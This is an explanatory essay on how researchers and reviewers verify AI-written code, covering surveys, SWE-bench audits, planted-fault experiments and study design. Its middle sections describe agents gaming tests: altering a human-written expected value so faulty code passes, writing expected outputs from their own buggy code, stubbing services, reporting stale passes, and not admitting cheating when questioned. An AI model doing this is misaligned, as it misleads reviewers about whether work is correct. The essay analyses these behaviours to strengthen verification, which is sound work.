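Many scientists use model-written code without a formal review. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analyzes 506 usable accounts from researchers, mostly at US universities, who each described one occasion in 2025 when they used AI for programming and how they judged the result. Running the code was the most common check. Researchers compared the output with a known result in 7.5% of the accounts, mentioned a test suite in only 2.8%, and mentioned a check by another person in 2.0%.

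Some of these informal checks were good. One researcher made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out, and ran the code on them. A person produced both the inputs and the expected outputs, so this test was probably more independent than a large test suite written by the model would have been. Others only checked that the code ran without errors.

Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they described, or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of .33) and in their ability to do the task alone (.30). People may have left out checks that seemed too obvious to mention, which would weaken any link between method and confidence. Still, we can learn little from a colleague's assurance that the code is fine unless we also know how they checked it.

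### Who supplies each part of a test?

A test needs inputs, expected outputs, an environment to run in and a report of what happened. The environment includes the data, the settings and any other software the program depends on. Each part can come from a person, a model or another source, such as an older program.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to make delivery free for orders of $50 or more and charge $5 for delivery on smaller orders. The agent's code makes delivery free only above $50, so it wrongly charges $5 for delivery on an order of exactly $50.

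| Part of the test | Who or what may supply it | What can happen if the model supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The reviewer, past orders, a random generator or the model | The model tries orders of $40 and $80, but not $50. |
| Expected outputs | The reviewer, the shop's written rules, an older program or the model | The model runs its own code on $50 and records the $5 charge as correct. |
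| Environment | The project's test system, the reviewer's computer or the model | The model replaces the delivery service with a stand-in that always answers "free". |
| Report of the result | The test system's log, the reviewer's own screen or the model's summary | The model reports a pass from before its last edit. |

If the model gets its expected outputs by running the faulty code, the test for $50 expects a $5 charge. The test passes, and it looks thorough because it covers the exact boundary. A developer who later corrects the code will see the test fail and may conclude that the correction was wrong.

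Suppose the project already has a test, written by a person, that expects free delivery on a $50 order. The agent's code fails it, so the agent changes the expected delivery charge to $5 and describes this as updating an outdated test. Every check now passes, but the project has lost a test that was independent of the model. A ban on editing tests would be too strict, because some edits are legitimate, for example if the shop has just raised its free-delivery threshold. The reviewer can run the original tests on the new code and ask for a reason for each failure.

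The agent might attach a staged demonstration, such as a recording in which a customer orders $80 worth of goods and gets free delivery. The recording is real, but it shows an input that works, and the web page may be using a stand-in for the delivery service. Programmers often use stand-ins to keep tests from sending out real parcels, so the agent isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Reviewers learn more if they open the page themselves, connect it to a realistic copy of the service and order something for exactly $50, the threshold for free delivery.

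The test report is the easiest part to produce independently of the model, because the project's test system can rerun the tests and keep its own log. Rerunning the agent's tests on a clean computer can also prevent the agent's environment from affecting the results, as long as the agent hasn't changed the configuration. But the inputs and expected outputs still come from the model, so a reviewer who reruns the tests can confirm that they pass without knowing whether they expect the right answers.

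A model can write wrong tests without cheating, because it can misread the request and write tests that match its misreading.

Some agents cheat, and asking them about it is not a reliable check. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had tried to cheat, the models didn't always admit it, and they called it wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some may have sincerely misunderstood what the rules allowed. A transcript the agent can't edit is better evidence than its answer.

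### What a passing test leaves out

In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the agent controls none of the four parts of the test. The project's developers write the tests, the agent doesn't see them while it works, and the benchmark runs them and records the result. METR's study of maintainers therefore gives some idea of what even fairly independent tests miss.

METR recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed fixes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They knew that the fixes had passed an automated grader.

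On average, the share of fixes that maintainers would merge was 35 percentage points below the share that passed the grader. Maintainers accepted 68% of human-written fixes that had already been merged, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 to adjust for their strictness. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. After the adjustment, the average gap was 24 points.

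Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they thought the fix broke other code or did not solve the problem. Nobody could run the code, so the maintainers identified these functional problems by reading it. They may have been wrong about some, and running the code might have settled the matter.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable fixes. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The fixes were also small; the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may be smaller now. The kinds of problems that the tests missed will probably change more slowly than the percentages.

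Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the audited problems |
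|---|---|
| Tests require particular details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description. An otherwise correct solution failed if it gave the function any other name. In another problem, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

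The 59.4% applies to problems that were difficult for o3, and flawed tests can make a problem difficult. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one where the grader had rejected a valid fix. That sample is small, and the maintainers judged particular fixes, many of which may have been wrong anyway, whereas OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject a correct solution.

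OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit led it to estimate that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. It found some tests that were too strict and others that let incomplete fixes pass. So a failing test written by someone else is a reason to investigate, but the fault may be in the test. In the delivery example, a reviewer could trace a failure at $50 to the shop's rule, but it would be much harder to justify a failure caused by a function's name.

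### Faults that only a specification reveals

Some code looks sensible and runs without errors but breaks a rule the reviewer doesn't know. Zietsman (2026) planted such faults in short Python functions and asked AI models to review them. No people reviewed the code, but the experiments show why a second opinion can fail if nobody has written the rule down.

Each experiment used five functions, each with one fault, and every model reviewed each function five times. Zietsman also prepared an executable specification, a set of scenarios that a computer could run, in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then this should be the result".

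Claude found all the textbook faults, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Zietsman then tested faults that broke the conventions of particular industries. At first, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with the rule. After Zietsman replaced these with neutral comments, Claude still found three of the five faults every time and a fourth in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, a wrong method of estimating interest rates between two known points. Instead, it raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

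The third experiment used four reviewers, two of them based on Anthropic's models. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each fault.

| Function with the planted fault | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
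| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function required a reserve of 45 minutes for jets and 30 for piston aircraft, the reverse of the official rule. All five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped values as the official rule. Gemini caught the fault every time, so a model from another company can help. But no model found the fault in the diagnosis function, which allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to appear as the main diagnosis.

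Running the fuel function wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule, because the result, 45 minutes for a jet, seems reasonable. A pilot already knows the rule and might spot the mistake in either the output or the code.

The scenarios caught every fault in all three experiments, but Zietsman knew where the faults were and aimed the scenarios at them, so a real specification would miss some. The experiments also don't show that running a specification works better than reading one, since Claude could use the rules when they were in the comments. The benefit may come mostly from having the right rule, with execution making it easy to recheck the code after every change.

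People may add most to a review by another model by supplying project context. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, missing project context was the most common explanation for why AI-authored pull requests were harder to approve, mentioned by 64 of 158 people. A rule that exists only in a company's internal documents, or in an employee's memory, is unlikely to be in any model's training data.

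### Should teams ship code that nobody has read?

Agarwal and colleagues also collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used an AI model to label the arguments in a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They then built, largely by hand, a theory of how agents affect code review. Their work shows what practitioners argue, but not how many hold each view. Some of the texts came from companies that sell review tools.

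One argument for leaving code unread is that agents produce changes faster than people can read them. A reviewer with hundreds of requests will end up skimming, and careful tests of what the program does may well catch more than a hurried glance at every change.

Hidden scenarios make this case much stronger. People write scenarios describing what users should be able to do and keep them where the agent can't see them. After the agent builds the program, a separate system runs it on the scenarios and records the results. For the shop, a scenario with an order of exactly $50 would expose the fault without anyone looking at the line that caused it. The inputs, expected outputs and report would all come from outside the model.

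The scenarios have to stay hidden, though, and that is difficult. An agent that gets detailed feedback after each failure can gradually work out what they contain. SWE-bench kept its tests from the agents during each task, but the problems and fixes were public. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some of them from memory. In one task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from a project's release notes.

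People who want someone to read the code argue that running a program doesn't reveal how well it is designed. In the survey, 43 of the 158 explanations mentioned unnecessary complexity, duplication or hard-to-maintain code. If the agent copies the shop's delivery rule into three places, for example, every scenario still passes. But if the shop raises the threshold to $60 a year later and another agent updates only two of the copies, some customers will see one price in the basket and another at the checkout.

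Supporters of unread code can reply that a good scenario would catch the mismatch and an agent could then easily repair it. That would work if the scenarios covered all three places, but someone who had read the code would have known there were three. We don't yet have the evidence to settle this, which would take a study that follows read and unread code for years and records failures and repair costs.

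One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." If this leaves nobody on the team who knows how the program works, the team may struggle to repair it when it fails in a way that no scenario covered. They may also find it harder to write good scenarios, since knowing how a program works often suggests how it could break.

Many teams could reasonably compromise by requiring human approval only for changes that matter and sending routine ones through automated checks, which is one proposal in Agarwal and colleagues' collection. A small internal tool that a team can easily replace may not need a human reader, but code that handles passwords or payments does, because a program can pass every ordinary scenario and still let an attacker in. However, somebody has to decide which changes are routine, and if the agent does, the misunderstanding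 behind a faulty change could also keep that change from the person who would have noticed the mistake.

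## How can one measure whether running code makes reviewers more independent?

If an automated verifier screens every program first, a reviewer adds protection only by rejecting faulty programs that the verifier approved. The relevant measure is therefore the share of those programs that the reviewer rejects. If the verifier approves 20 faulty programs and the reviewer rejects seven, this catch rate is 35%.

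A reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this rate. In the invented example below, one group reads 200 programs and another group runs them.

| Programs | Readers judge correctly | Runners judge correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 correct programs | 80 | 88 |
| 80 faulty programs that the verifier rejected | 48 | 68 |
| 20 faulty programs that the verifier approved | 7 | 7 |
| All 200 | 135 (67.5%) | 163 (81.5%) |

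Reviewers who run the code are 14 percentage points more accurate, but all the extra faults they find are in programs that the verifier had already stopped, so 13 faulty programs still get past both checks. This could easily happen if the reviewers try the same ordinary inputs as the verifier.

The runners are also less independent of the verifier. Readers catch 60% of the faulty programs that the verifier rejected and 35% of those it approved. Runners catch 85% and 35%, so their misses coincide more with the verifier's. An experiment therefore needs faulty programs that the verifier rejected as well as ones it approved. With only approved programs, a higher catch rate would show that running the code helps, but not whether it makes reviewers more independent or just better at finding every kind of fault.

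Accuracy also depends on how many of the programs are correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about 61% accuracy on an even mix. If 90% of the assertions had been correct, the same people would have scored about 71%, and someone who approved everything would have scored 90%. The programmers' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, so it did not reflect the difference in their accuracy.

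### An experiment that would answer the question

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this catch rate for AI reviewers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. After running stronger tests and rechecking every label, the researchers classified 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

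Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could run the code and write tests, but they couldn't see the scoring tests. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 33% of the wrong patches at low effort and 55% at high effort, and no model did better than 55% at any setting. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose tool relies on AI reviewers, though this result does little to promote it.

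All the AI reviewers could run code, so the experiment doesn't compare running with reading. A version for people could work as follows:

1. Collect faulty and correct programs by current models that a verifier approved, and add some faulty ones that it rejected. Write a full description of what each program should do.
2. Randomly assign reviewers to read the code without running it, run it without seeing it, or do both.
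3. Give everyone the same total time per program, including the time it takes to set up tests.
4. Hide the verifier's verdict and the share of programs that are faulty.
5. Ask for a verdict and a confidence rating. For each rejection, also ask for the fault or for an input that produces a wrong output.
6. Count how many correct programs each group rejects, as well as how many faulty ones it catches.

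The group that both reads and tests the code is the most realistic, since few reviewers would stop reading altogether. Giving each group equal time makes the comparison fair, because testing takes time away from reading.

Step 4 matters because knowing the verdict could change how people review. Some might relax if they know that a program has passed, as METR's maintainers did, and others might look harder for whatever the tests missed. A follow-up experiment could test this by telling half of the reviewers the verdict.

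Wrong rejections matter because a reviewer who rejects everything catches 100% of faults. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 AI models review 114 pairs of short hardware designs, one faulty and one correct in each pair, without simulating them. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

A reviewer can also reject a faulty program for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty hardware designs but correctly explained what was wrong with only 41%. A person who rejects a program because of an imaginary fault hasn't found the real one, and a developer who follows that person's advice may leave it in place.

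The labels are probably the hardest part to get right. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels when they rechecked them. Even after that, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. When those 32 patches were excluded, the advantage of high effort was no longer statistically supported for any model.

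People who had only the bug report would face the same problem, and some reasonable approvals would count as misses. A full description avoids this but makes the task easier than ordinary review, where the reviewer often has to work out what the program should do.

### Twelve more catches out of 60

Suppose each group judges 60 faulty programs that the verifier approved. Readers catch 21 of them, or 35%, and runners catch 33, or 55%. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of:

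√(0.35 × 0.65 / 60 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 60) ≈ 0.089

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from roughly 3 to 37 points, so running the code might barely help or might double the catch rate.

Suppose each group also judges 60 correct programs, and readers wrongly reject 9 and runners 12. In a batch of 100 approved programs, 20 of them faulty, readers would catch 7 of the faulty ones and wrongly reject 12 correct ones. Runners would catch 11 and wrongly reject 16. Whether four more catches are worth four more wrong rejections depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

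This interval assumes that all the judgements are independent, but 60 judgements could come from just six people who each review ten programs. If one of them happens to be an excellent tester, that person alone could add several catches to the group's total. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. ρ is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if they are identical. With ten judgements per person and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.4, so the interval widens to between −4 and 44 points. It includes zero, so the experiment no longer shows that running the code helps.

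*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies a similar correction to tests of AI models and describes it as a sliding scale. At one end, clustering makes no difference, and at the other, each cluster counts as a single observation, so the 60 judgements would amount to only six.

Accounting for repeated runs on the same code can change a study's conclusion. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, Kwon (2026) ran AI review systems three times each on eight pieces of code with planted faults. One system found the fault in 22 of its 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating all the runs as independent gives a p-value of .017. But in 21 of 32 combinations of system and code, all three runs had the same result. When Kwon treated each piece of code as one unit, the p-value rose to .0625.

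Using only a few programs causes the same problem, because the result then depends heavily on which programs the researchers chose. In the older experiments on reading and testing, the method that performed better often changed from one program to the next. The study of assertions used a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and between items.

Adding people and programs therefore helps more than collecting extra judgements from the same few people. To estimate the difference to within 10 points, each group would need about 180 independent judgements of faulty programs. With a design effect of 1.9, each group would need about 350, or 35 people who each judge ten faulty programs along with some correct ones. Fewer people would be enough if everyone used all the audit formats on different programs, as Basili and Selby's participants did with their three techniques,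 because a skilled reviewer would then raise the results for every format rather than just one.

### Can planted faults replace a model's own?

Such an experiment needs many programs with known faults. One way to create them is to plant faults, called seeded faults, in correct programs. A person can plant the faults by hand, or a tool can make small changes automatically, such as replacing one operator with another. Each changed version is called a mutant.

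In mutation analysis, a test set's mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests can distinguish from the original program (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*).

For the shop that charges $5 for delivery unless the order total is at least $50, a correct program might contain the condition `total >= 50`. A reviewer tests the program with orders of $40 and $80, then with one of exactly $50.

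| Change to the correct program | Tests of $40 and $80 | After adding $50 |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<=` | Detect it | Detect it |
| The $5 charge becomes $0 | Detect it | Detect it |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Miss it | Detect it |
| `50` becomes `49.995` | Miss it | Miss it |

No test can detect the last change, because no order total includes half a cent. It is an equivalent mutant, meaning it behaves exactly like the original program, so researchers should leave it out of the score. The first two tests then detect two of the three remaining mutants, and all three tests detect every one.

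Researchers could measure independence by taking only the mutants that the verifier's tests miss and counting how many the reviewer's tests detect. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a way to produce suitable mutants. A language model receives a correct program and its basic tests, and has to write a faulty version that passes those tests but fails at least one hidden, stronger test.

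Mutation analysis is a better measure of how well reviewers choose inputs than of whether they would reject faulty code. It counts a mutant as detected if its output differs from the original program's, so the correct program serves as the oracle. A reviewer who receives only a faulty program has no correct output to compare against, so even one with a good mutation score might not notice that an output is wrong.

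There is decent evidence that mutants resemble real faults, but the match is far from perfect. Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs and found that 73% were coupled to common kinds of mutants, meaning that tests that detect those mutants also tend to detect the fault. Another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of mutants, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all.

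They also found that test suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults, but suite size may explain much of this, because larger suites usually detect more mutants and more real faults. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found correlations mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but only between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of the same size. Suites with the very highest scores still found significantly more of the real faults than random suites of the same size.

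If reviewers who run code write more tests than reviewers who only read it could, their mutation scores will rise partly because of the number of tests. The extra tests are a benefit of running code, but the higher score is weak evidence that they cover what the verifier overlooked.

Faults that people plant by hand may be too difficult to find. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, while hand-seeded faults seem harder to detect. McAleese and colleagues made theirs difficult on purpose by asking contractors to check that an AI critic missed each planted bug at least once in three attempts. The planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot. But the natural bugs had all been caught by a person before, which probably made them easier than average.

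Mutants may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real model-written bugs but only 9 of 504 mutants (p < .001), possibly because a mutant changes a single visible detail, whereas a model's own mistake is part of code that looks right as a whole. The experiment included no human reviewers, but people could easily have the same difficulty.

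*Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and AI-inserted bugs, says that naturally occurring model faults would be more realistic but are infeasible to collect at scale. This seems too pessimistic for code that passes its tests. Shen and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected 2,682 (about 19%) of 14,446 patches that 39 agents had written and SWE-bench Verified had passed. At that rate, researchers who wanted 60 faulty programs would have to check around 320 passing patches and then confirm the labels by hand. This is a lot of work, but it would produce the kind of faults that reviewers actually face.

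### What the existing experiments can tell us

The table compares the designs of the main human studies, including two that come close to isolating a verifier's misses.

| Study | Was the code model-written? | Did some people only read? | Could everyone run the code? | Did the study isolate a verifier's misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Selby | No | Yes | No | No |
| Perry and colleagues | Partly, in the assistant group | No | Yes | No |
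| Ferdowsi and colleagues (LEAP) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhong and colleagues (APEL) | Yes | No | No; they saw outputs that the system produced | No |
| Fakhoury and colleagues (TiCoder) | Yes, except for the correct solutions | No | Yes | No |
| Zhuo and colleagues (BigCodeArena) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| McAleese and colleagues | Yes, with bugs planted by people | No | Yes | Partly; an AI critic was supposed to miss each planted bug at least sometimes |
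| METR | Yes, with some human-written changes | Yes, everyone | No | Partly; the grader had passed the changes, but nobody labelled the faults independently |

Only Basili and Selby compared people who read with people who ran the code, and their programs were human-written.

Wen and colleagues' data might offer a partial answer. A researcher could treat the two simplest tests for each problem as the verifier, pick out the wrong programs that passed both, and count how many the reviewers rejected. There would still be no comparison group of reviewers who only read the code.

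METR's maintainers did nearly the right task, but the study had no independent labels, so it can't be used to measure how many of their rejections caught real faults or how many faults they missed.

Other recent work compares people's verdicts with those of automated judges. For *hacktrace* (2026), a person examined 305 records of coding runs for signs of reward hacking without seeing the existing labels, most of which came from an AI judge. The person agreed with the labels 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels were reasonable, but weaker evidence of independence, because two reviewers with the same blind spot would also agree, and the person used a language model to help read the code.

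Reviews of flagged cases, like CAISI's search for cheating, can't measure shared misses. *EvilGenie* assumed that every unflagged solution was legitimate, so its count of reward hacking was a minimum. Someone would have had to review a random sample of the unflagged solutions to estimate how much the automated methods had missed.
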